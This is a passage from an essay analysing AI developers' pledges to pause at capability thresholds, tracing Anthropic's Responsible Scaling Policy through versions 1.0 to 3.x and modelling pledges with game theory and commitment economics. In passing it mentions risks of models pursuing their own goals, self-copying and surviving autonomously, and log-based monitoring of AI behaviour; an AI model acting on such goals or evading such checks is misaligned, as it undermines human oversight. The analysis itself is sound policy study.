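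The correlation can also make the pledge more valuable. A developer far ahead of its rivals has less to lose by pausing, because it will probably still be ahead when it resumes. Its pause also does more good, because no one else is about to build the same thing. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, the developer has more to lose, and its pause may delay the danger by only those few weeks.

To test this, suppose the value of a pause depends on the developer's lead rather than on how severe the crossing is. A pause is worth 100 when the developer has a clear lead and 10 when a rival is close. The pledge raises the chance of a pause by 0.7 in the first case and does not change it in the second. If the developer has a clear lead in half of all crossings, the pledge again fits the favourable pattern and is worth 10.5.

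But if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, half is much too high. With a clear lead in only one crossing in ten, there are 30 such crossings in the thousand histories and 21 extra pauses, so the pledge is worth 2.1. That is about five times the value of roughly 0.4 that multiplying the averages would have given, so the objection is right that the correlation can help. The pledge is still worth fairly little, because it works only when there is a clear lead, which is rare.

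Whether a lead is clear also depends on how long the pause must last. A company three months ahead can probably stay in front if it pauses for six weeks, as Anthropic is doing, but not if it pauses for two years. Karnofsky thought a few developers might slow down somewhat if they were far ahead of everyone else, but the next level of protection might take years. If severe crossings need the longest pauses, a lead will mostly allow pauses after mild ones. A developer may also be ahead because its newest model is far more capable than anyone else's, and it would have the most to lose by holding back that model.

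A developer could also use this argument to justify racing now to build a lead that would let it pause later. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if so, the race for a lead may bring threshold crossings sooner for everyone, and in the example an increase of only about two percentage points was enough to cancel a weak pledge.

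Anthropic's current policy partly follows this reasoning. According to GovAI, the company starts from a lower level of safeguards than before and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It is promising less, but its promises mostly cover situations where it has a good chance of keeping them. Their value depends on how often Anthropic has a clear lead when a model crosses a threshold, and on whether it would admit to having one.

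## Why a developer may not keep the pledge when the trigger fires

Even a developer that honestly reports crossing the threshold may not pause. Making the pledge was useful and required little sacrifice, but keeping it means giving up much more. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and their work suggests a simple condition for when a pledge will hold.

### Time inconsistency

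A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to live there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But once people have built houses, the government's best course is to build the dams. People expect this, so they build the houses. The government's incentives change only because the houses now exist, not because anyone has learned anything new about floods.

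Before a model crosses the capability threshold, a pledge to pause earns an AI developer goodwill, helps it recruit, and may persuade politicians that they don't need a stricter law. By the time a model crosses it, the developer has already had most of these benefits but still has to pause.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling looked for ways to make promises believable. He describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him. The confession helps the victim because the kidnapper can now believe the promise. Similarly, Schelling says that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend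 them money.

### When keeping the pledge pays

A developer that cares only about its own interests keeps its pledge if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as by pausing. The losses from breaking it include trust, staff and any fines. The net loss from pausing is the profit and position the developer gives up, minus what it gains by avoiding accidents, lawsuits and a bad conscience. If those gains exceed what it gives up, the developer would pause even without a pledge.

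In the example, suppose the developer's net loss from pausing is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 8 after a mild crossing, and anywhere between −20 and 80 after a severe one. These units measure the developer's interests, not the world's. A fifth of each range is below zero, which gives the usual baseline of 0.2.

| Cost of breaking the pledge | Chance of a pause, mild crossing | Chance of a pause, severe crossing | Pledge's value to the world | Pledge's expected cost to the developer |
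|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 11.7 | 5.2 |

If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 7, the developer almost always keeps it after mild crossings and seldom does after severe ones, because the penalty is the same but the temptation is ten times larger. This is close to the unfavourable pattern that made an average adherence figure so misleading, and it arises here even though the developer is honest about the threshold. Raising the penalty from 7 to 10 makes the developer always keep the pledge after mild crossings but barely changes what it does after severe ones.

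The consequences of breaking a pledge might grow with the danger, since the public would probably be angrier if the model were more dangerous. But this helps only if outsiders can tell how dangerous the model is when the developer decides. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" where nobody can show convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high, which suggests that outsiders often can't judge the danger in time.

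The table also shows why a developer is unlikely to volunteer for a strong pledge. In an earlier example, a pledge earned any developer goodwill worth 4 units. For that much goodwill, a developer would sign the pledge that mostly works after mild crossings, which has an expected loss of 1.3, but refuse the one that works after severe crossings, which has an expected loss of 5.2.

### Rewriting the pledge first

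A developer nearing the threshold can also change the pledge before the trigger fires. This usually harms the developer less than breaking the pledge would, because critics can't yet point to a dangerous model that the developer should have stopped building.

The expected cost in the table shows when the developer would want to rewrite the pledge before a crossing. If the developer pauses only because of the pledge, it bears the net cost of pausing, and if it breaks the pledge, it loses 7. The average loss across mild and severe crossings is about 4.3. With a 30 percent chance of a crossing, the pledge's expected cost to the developer is therefore about 1.3. If rewriting the pledge would lose it less than that, and the pledge no longer earns it any goodwill, it should rewrite now, even though it would lose 7 by openly breaking the pledge. Once the chance of a crossing reaches 90 percent,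 a rewrite is worth up to 3.8 to the developer.

For an outsider, the pledge's value therefore depends on how likely it is to still be in force at a crossing, as well as how likely the developer is to keep it then. If the developer has a 50% chance of dropping the pledge before a crossing, regardless of its kind, the pledge's value falls from 2.1 to about 1.05.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had repeatedly told people to assume Anthropic would change its requirement for security against state-backed hackers before the company had to meet it. He thought the requirement was unachievable without drastic measures, and says Anthropic employees broadly dismissed this. Anthropic did drop the requirement before declaring that any model had triggered it.

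### Anthropic's pledge, version by version

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the protections a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning, with a roughly sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months.

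Under the policy, if a warning came and the next level's protections for storing the model were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and study the model. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could resume, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its storage protections in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

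Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. In the terms of the example, this would have lowered the cost of pausing.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of the company's decisions. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It also foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but said it would do this only in consultation with governments.

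In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules supporting it. It dropped the sixfold margin because it couldn't yet predict a model's abilities well enough to set one, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. That ability now led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards.

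Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year of its policy it finished one round of tests three days late, left some standard techniques out of its tests, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems believable. But it also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and the new version relaxed the rules on the testing interval and the margin that it had just failed to follow.

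The threshold for AI research first appeared in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. In March 2025, version 2.1 split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher one was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of growth in effective compute, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. It estimated that pace at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in a year. Crossing it would require Anthropic to have, at a minimum, security against theft by states.

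Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's promise to write the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, because, the company said, dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Version 2.2, in May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. Anthropic activated that level the same month. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. This argument may well be right, but the example also predicts that a company will narrow a requirement just as it falls due.

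Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contained a pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the third level of security, and that security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training until it was. But the policy no longer included the earlier promise about finances. Anthropic instead promised to prepare procedures for a pause and to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen.

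On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. Crossing it would have required security that Anthropic already claimed to have and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, so removing the threshold did not spare Anthropic a pause.

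The more important change was to the higher threshold. Anthropic barely changed the definition, which is two years of progress compressed into one, but it moved security against state-backed theft into its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plan for that threshold now includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems will search for problems, and systematic checks of its models' behavior. It will publish a Risk Report on the results, which at least one outside reviewer will examine. It still promises to delay models in two situations that depend on its competitors.

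| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy | Significantly advancing AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2, 2025 | Interim measures, then restrictions, including a pause in training | Automating an entry-level researcher; a thousandfold gain in a year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors | Two years of progress in one |
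| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, and "free" to pause | The same, measured by AI capabilities overall |

Readers of version 3.0 had wondered whether the new threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress or only researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of progress, which is probably harder to double because more productive researchers would still have to share a limited supply of computing power. The company also made clear that it could pause whenever it thought fit, but this was never in doubt and gives outsiders no more reason to expect a pause. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, in April and May, strengthened the Trust's role in outside reviews and revised a weapons threshold. Another version followed in July, but the pledge to pause unilaterally has not returned.

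### The argument for dropping the pause

Karnofsky led the rewrite and has defended it most thoroughly. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so readers have reason to test his argument carefully. But the argument doesn't depend on his impartiality, and some of it counts against his own earlier work.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicts that no leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. If a company never cared about safety, its pledge does little, and the company will abandon it as soon as keeping it harms the business. If a company does care, the piece argues that a long pause would often be a mistake while less careful rivals carry on.

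Events in 2026 mostly support the prediction about long pauses. OpenAI's framework contributed to delays with Astra, but they lasted weeks and covered only part of the work. Anthropic's later delay was also short, and no published threshold required it. But the prediction is partly about whether companies expect to suffer for breaking their word, so it becomes more likely to come true if they all agree that nobody should hold them to their pledges.

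Habryka complains that people relied on the promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. They contrasted it with vaguer assurances and told him to hold the company to its thresholds. He also thinks the promise led people into strategic mistakes. When he warned that China would steal the most powerful American models, people answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this.

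One of the employees, Evan Hubinger, replied in the same discussion that he had only been disputing a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said the policy did make this clear, "right in the text", and that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to pass on private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and passes them all on. The user would hardly accept that the original question had only been about what the policy said at the time.

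Habryka's reading is more useful for valuing the pledge, because an outsider wants to know whether the company will pause. Hubinger's reading gives only the chance that it will pause if the policy survives. The critics' surprise is also reasonable, since Anthropic expected mostly incremental changes. But the policy allowed amendments from the start. Karnofsky also points out that METR's original proposal included an escape clause, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

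The number of people who relied on the promise is harder to establish. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and who had acted on it. A commenter who had discussed funding for AI security with many people about a year earlier couldn't remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy, though he thought the policy might have played some part.

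Karnofsky also argues that an unrealistic pledge distorts a company's planning, besides putting pressure on its threshold findings. To prepare for the next level of security, Anthropic could try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that it wouldn't have to meet the requirement soon. He compares this to a race, where a runner who tries to beat a personal best will probably finish faster than one who tries to break the world record. He therefore thinks the old requirements and the new roadmap of achievable goals couldn't coexist, because staff wouldn't have known which to work towards.

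This is a good argument against promising what a company can't deliver, but a weaker one against pausing. The old policy required Anthropic to wait until any missing safeguards were ready, so the requirement was impossible to meet only if Anthropic kept to its schedule. Karnofsky answers that a pause of perhaps several years would have been bad on the merits, and the case for dropping the pledge depends much more on that claim than on the distorted planning.

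Karnofsky also argues that strict rules go wrong when nobody can foresee the circumstances. A company may follow the letter of a rule that its staff find unreasonable, or spend its effort on a safeguard that turns out to matter little. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situations, and he has described them in a private document. But he has very little confidence that anyone could write a clear rule for them, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on what evidence would persuade people.

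Habryka asked him to publish the document, which would certainly help. Without it, outsiders must trust a company to recognise the right moment and then act against its own interests. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz's objection to that assurance applies here too, and a company that has just withdrawn a more specific promise is harder to trust.

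Karnofsky also argues that if companies won't pause alone, it is more honest to admit it, because the public and regulators should know. He thinks that abandoning the pledge at the last possible moment would have been worse, because it would have taught other companies that they can scrap such commitments whenever they become inconvenient.

Anthropic's announcement helped outsiders by revealing that its pledge was weak, but it also removed most of the damage to its reputation that the company would have suffered by carrying on. In the example, cutting the breaking cost from 7 to 0 loses the whole 2.1 units. Outsiders will find it harder to replace that pressure because, as GovAI observes, the new Risk Reports rest largely on the company's own account. Karnofsky replies that missing a public goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He concedes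 that this is a weaker incentive than possibly having to stop training, but he thinks more realistic goals may make up for it.

### Did Anthropic learn something or give in?

A change of plan isn't time-inconsistent if the planner has learned something important. Karnofsky says the rewrite reflects what he learned, and he has some evidence. He recalls that the first policies appeared a few months after well-known scientists began to warn of catastrophe, when hopes for strict AI regulation were near their peak. He expected governments to take over much of the burden, but they didn't.

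But he also admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when he helped to design these policies, he already doubted that companies could secure their models against states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought that companies would push back on what they couldn't achieve and that people would "figure something out". So part of the difficulty was foreseeable, and Habryka foresaw it. The political disappointment seems to have been a real surprise, while the trouble with security seems more like a problem that everyone hoped would come later.

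Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. This suggests that amending a pledge takes substantial effort, at least at a company where many employees care about it. He would like it to be somewhat easier in future. He also says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. Holding companies to their word can therefore lead them to promise less, as in the example, where the developer signs the weak pledge and refuses the strong one.

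### When a rule beats discretion

Kydland and Prescott favoured rules because a government that decides afresh each time can't make people believe its announcements. But a rule sometimes requires the wrong action, so whether a strict pledge is worth having depends on how often a pause would backfire and how well the developer would choose without the pledge.

Suppose a pause after a developer crosses the capability threshold would either do 55 units of good or 55 units of harm, and only the developer can tell which. If it always follows a rule to pause, it pauses in both cases. If it uses its own judgement, it never makes a harmful pause, but it makes only 20 percent of the helpful ones. The rule is then better as long as fewer than about 44 percent of pauses would do harm. If the developer would make 80 percent of the helpful pauses without the rule, the rule would be better only if fewer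 than about 17 percent would do harm.

Much of the dispute over Anthropic is about the size of these two figures. People who think that unilateral pauses often backfire and that Anthropic's leaders have good judgement should prefer discretion, while people who think any company in a race will find reasons to carry on should prefer the rule, even if they accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure inside Anthropic seems to support the second view more than he acknowledges.

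Rules also work better for some actions than for others. A rule can require a developer to tell its board about a dangerous test result, or publish the result within a month, without anyone having to foresee the politics of 2028. A short automatic halt, such as Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, can do only limited harm if it proves unnecessary. It is much harder to write a good rule in advance for an open-ended pause.

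### What the laws enforce

A law can raise the cost of breaking a pledge. It does much less if the company may rewrite the pledge first.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what it will do in response. The law doesn't set the threshold or require a pause. A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is material. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of holding back a leading model.

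SB 53 also applies to the framework that a developer publishes to comply with it, and that framework need not include everything the developer has promised elsewhere. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including those in SB 53. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

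New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that companies could not have revised. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

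The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. They may revise their safety frameworks, but they must record and explain the changes and send the revised versions to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

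A fine based on turnover at least grows with the company, though not with the danger of the particular model. EU officials can also question whether a weaker framework still satisfies the EU AI Act, so a company can't escape its duties just by lowering its own standards. However, companies still propose their own risk limits, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026. It is too early to know whether it would fine a company that carried on after a disputed threshold crossing.

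### Other ways to make a pledge hold

Requiring board approval slows a rewrite of the pledge and forces executives to explain themselves. Anthropic's policy has required this since version 1.0, and the board approved version 3.0. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted on amendments, but the policy gives it no veto. Since version 3.0, the policy has also required the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that rivals already pose. A board can stop a hasty decision, but it is less likely to stop one that most of the company's leaders support.

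Legal liability grows with the damage, so it could deter a developer from breaking its pledge in severe cases, where a fixed penalty would be too small. If a developer ignored its own published safeguards and someone suffered harm, a court might treat the broken policy as evidence of negligence. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster a hundred times worse than one that would already bankrupt it. The developer may also reasonably expect that crossing the threshold will usually not lead to disaster.

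A *forfeitable bond* would be closer to Schelling's remedy. The developer would deposit money with a trustee and lose it if it crossed the threshold and carried on without the promised safeguards. To raise the example's cost of breaking from 7 to 70, the bond would have to be worth 63 units to the developer, and its terms would have to prevent the developer from amending the pledge and taking the money back. A developer that gains only 4 units of goodwill wouldn't offer such a bond voluntarily, so a government or a group of large customers would probably have to insist on it. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide whether a crossing had happened, because otherwise the bond would mainly give the developer a reason not to declare one.

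It may be easier to reduce what a developer loses by pausing. In the example, cutting that loss by 7 units has the same effect on the developer's choice as adding 7 to what it loses by breaking its word, and it works even if nobody enforces the pledge. A developer could keep cash in reserve, write delays into its contracts with customers and investors, and avoid commitments that depend on releasing a new model by a certain date. Anthropic's promise in 2023 to plan its finances for a pause was a step in this direction. It got much less attention than the promise to pause, and it was gone from the policy by 2025.

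## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A common objection to a pledge to pause is that a careful developer would stop while less careful rivals carried on and took the lead. METR raised this problem when it proposed such policies in 2023. Critics of a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development made a similar complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. In the introduction to version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gives this objection as the reason it no longer promises to act alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and more responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

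Part of the objection is that a lone pause does little good when a reckless rival is close behind, though a developer that continues adds a dangerous model of its own. The other part is that a developer willing to pause alongside its rivals may be afraid to pause without them. Simple game theory shows when that fear is enough to stop everyone from pausing, and what kind of promise would help.

### Two games

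Suppose two developers have crossed the capability threshold, and each must decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and measure each developer's own interests, not the world's. The two games differ only in what a developer gets by racing while its rival pauses.

| The developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
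| Race, in the stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

The *stag hunt* is named after a Jean-Jacques Rousseau story in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. In this game, a developer prefers to pause if it is sure its rival will too. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is at least as good as racing when p is two-thirds or more.

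A pledge can therefore change what a rival does. In the main example, the pledge raises the chance of a pause after a crossing to 0.55. A rival that believes this figure expects a payoff of 2.2 from pausing and 2.55 from racing, so it races. If both developers think this way, neither pauses, although both would rather pause together. If each put the other's chance of pausing at 0.7, pausing would be worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both would pause. The earlier estimates of a pledge's value left out this effect.

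Withdrawing a pledge can have the opposite effect. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still thought honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that companies wouldn't follow. In a stag hunt, though, that honesty can end cooperation if it lowers a rival's confidence from just above two-thirds to just below.

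In the *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is better by 1 if the rival pauses and by 2 if the rival races, so pausing is never the better choice, however confident a developer is that its rival will pause. Both developers race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paused.

This assumes that each developer chooses once and can't react. A real pause lasts for weeks or months, and a developer that catches its rival racing can resume its own work. Suppose a developer that secretly races gets 5 until its rival notices and 2 afterwards. If the rival notices halfway through the planned pause, the racing developer averages 3.5 over the pause, less than the 4 it would get by pausing honestly. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than two-thirds of the pause. So two developers might manage a joint pause without a contract if they could watch each other closely.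 But the calculation fails if a few weeks of secret work would give the cheating developer a lead its rival could never close, which is what people fear will happen when AI starts to speed up AI research.

### "I will if you will"

A developer might promise a rival, "I will pause if you pause." If both developers promise this and both keep racing, neither has broken its promise. The promises are again material conditionals, which are true whenever their condition is false. Each company can truthfully say for years that it is waiting for the other.

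The promises might still help in a stag hunt. If one developer paused first, the other would want to follow, because its payoff would be 4 for pausing too and 3 for racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second developer would get 5 for racing and 4 for pausing, so its promise would be its only reason to pause.

A better promise depends on what the rival has *signed*, which is settled before anyone has to pause. For example, a contract enforced by a court or regulator could read, "I will pause if you have signed this same contract; otherwise I am free to race." In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer's payoffs are now as follows.

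| The developer's choice | Rival races | Rival signs | Rival pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sign | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pause regardless | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If both developers sign, both pause and get 4. If one backed out before signing, the contract wouldn't bind its rival either, and the one that backed out would get 2. Neither has a reason to back out, so both signing is what game theorists call an *equilibrium*. Signing is never worse than racing, because a developer that signs alone isn't obliged to do anything. But it is also an equilibrium for both to race without a contract, so the contract makes a joint pause possible without guaranteeing it.

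Enforcing the contract matters more than wording it cleverly. Once both have signed, each could still gain 1 by breaking the contract while the other paused, so the penalty must exceed 1. For real companies, the gain could be enormous. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also violate antitrust law, so the companies would probably want a government's approval.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an idealised version of conditional pledges. Each player submits a computer program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's code. Cooperation is an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if both players submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Comparing code avoids the circularity of "I will if you will". If each program ran the other to find out what it would do, neither would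 ever finish.

Comparing text is brittle, however, since two programs that do the same thing but differ by one comma would defect against each other. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without checking the other program in a small, random share of cases, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs run each other, the chain of simulations ends because one of them eventually cooperates without checking. The closest equivalent in AI might be a short unilateral pause, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, which gives rivals something definite to match. The comparison is loose, since companies can't read each other's intentions the way programs read code.

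In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed more generally that in any two-player game, voluntary conditional commitments can produce every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each developer can secure 2 by racing, so a joint pause qualifies, but so do much less equal deals. For example, if the developers tossed a coin to decide whether both would pause or only the weaker one would, the stronger would average 4.5 and the weaker 2, the same as the weaker would get in a race. The theorem shows that an agreement is possible, but the developers would still have to bargain over which one.

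### More than two developers

Fear of being left behind grows with the number of rivals. Suppose the stag hunt's payoff of 4 requires every rival to pause, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. Three rivals would all pause with probability 0.73, which is enough to make pausing worthwhile. With four rivals, the probability falls to 0.66, just under the two-thirds needed, so the developer races.

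An *assurance contract* deals with this by taking effect only when enough parties have signed. On many crowdfunding sites, backers pay only if a project reaches its target, so nobody loses money by pledging early. For AI developers, the contract might require a pause once the capability threshold is crossed, but only if, say, the five leading companies had signed.

It is hard to choose how many companies must sign before the contract takes effect. If each of five companies would sign with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all five sign is about 0.33, and the chance that at least four sign is about 0.74. But a contract that takes effect with four leaves one company free to race, and that company might be the most reckless. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and it has never come into force. The Kyoto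 Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for 55 percent of all rich countries' emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter among the rich countries.

### What the real clauses say

None of the best-known clauses about rivals in AI safety policies is a contract of this sort. Most are excuses for not pausing, though some are much easier to use than others.

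The escape clause METR suggested in 2023 is demanding. A developer could use it only if it believed the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Even then, METR thought the developer might continue scaling only "in some scenarios", while working with governments on immediate limits that would bind everyone, including itself. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It couldn't describe the danger as hypothetical or blame it entirely on others.

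The escape clause in Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie paper is much looser. The developer wouldn't have to believe the rival was dangerous or try anything else before using it, though Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language.

Anthropic's position on rivals changed almost completely between 2023 and 2025. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged the danger of its models against a baseline that left out other companies' AI, which it said was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that its models could not acceptably pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, though it foresaw an exception in an extreme emergency.

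By version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in May 2025, a footnote allowed almost exactly that excuse. It applied if another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, on the grounds that it would add only a little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate, but it didn't promise to show that its addition to the risk was small. METR had wanted developers to lobby before using such a clause, but Anthropic promised to do so only afterwards.

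OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a stricter version. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, not just that it is on track to. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change or remove this clause.

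OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than its rival should prevent a full race to the bottom, but the least careful developer can still lead every other company to weaken its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and every company starts at 10. If one drops to 2, a company with OpenAI's clause could drop to 3, provided it judged the extra risk small, and still truthfully say it was safer than its rival. Every other company could then make the same argument. Each might be right that its own change added little risk, even if the changes together added a lot.

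### A condition for pausing

Under Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic may continue by default but must delay in two situations. This reverses the earlier clauses, which require the developer to hold back unless an exception applies.

The first situation is a clear lead. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, all competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. It also promises a significant effort to copy any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay for that.

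How much Anthropic's pledge requires depends on its exact wording. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead, but it can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has one. The duty to match careful competitors applies only if "all competitors" are careful, so one careless company cancels it. "Highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so Appendix A requires no delay when a model crosses a weapons threshold.

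| Clause | What rivals must be doing | Effect | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Scaling at unacceptably high risk | May continue | Pause |
| Anthropic 2.2, 2025 | Crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or about to | May lower safeguards | Keep safeguards or pause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Building or releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Keep safeguards |
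| Anthropic 3.0, 2026 | Far behind, or all with strong safety arguments | Must delay | Carry on |

The last column probably matters most, because companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. In all four clauses the developer makes that judgement itself.

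In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky acknowledges that Appendix A signals intentions but doesn't solve a coordination problem, which would need a different mechanism. He rejects a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors, because it could force the company into a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He expects that if Anthropic found strong protection against AI systems pursuing their own goals, it would publish the evidence or offer it to rivals privately. He thinks that if every company did the same, commitments like these could do a good deal to prevent a race to the bottom.

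That hope has the same weakness as "I will if you will". If every leading company promised to match careful competitors, and none could make a strong safety argument, they could all race without breaking their promises.

### What an escape clause does to a pledge's value

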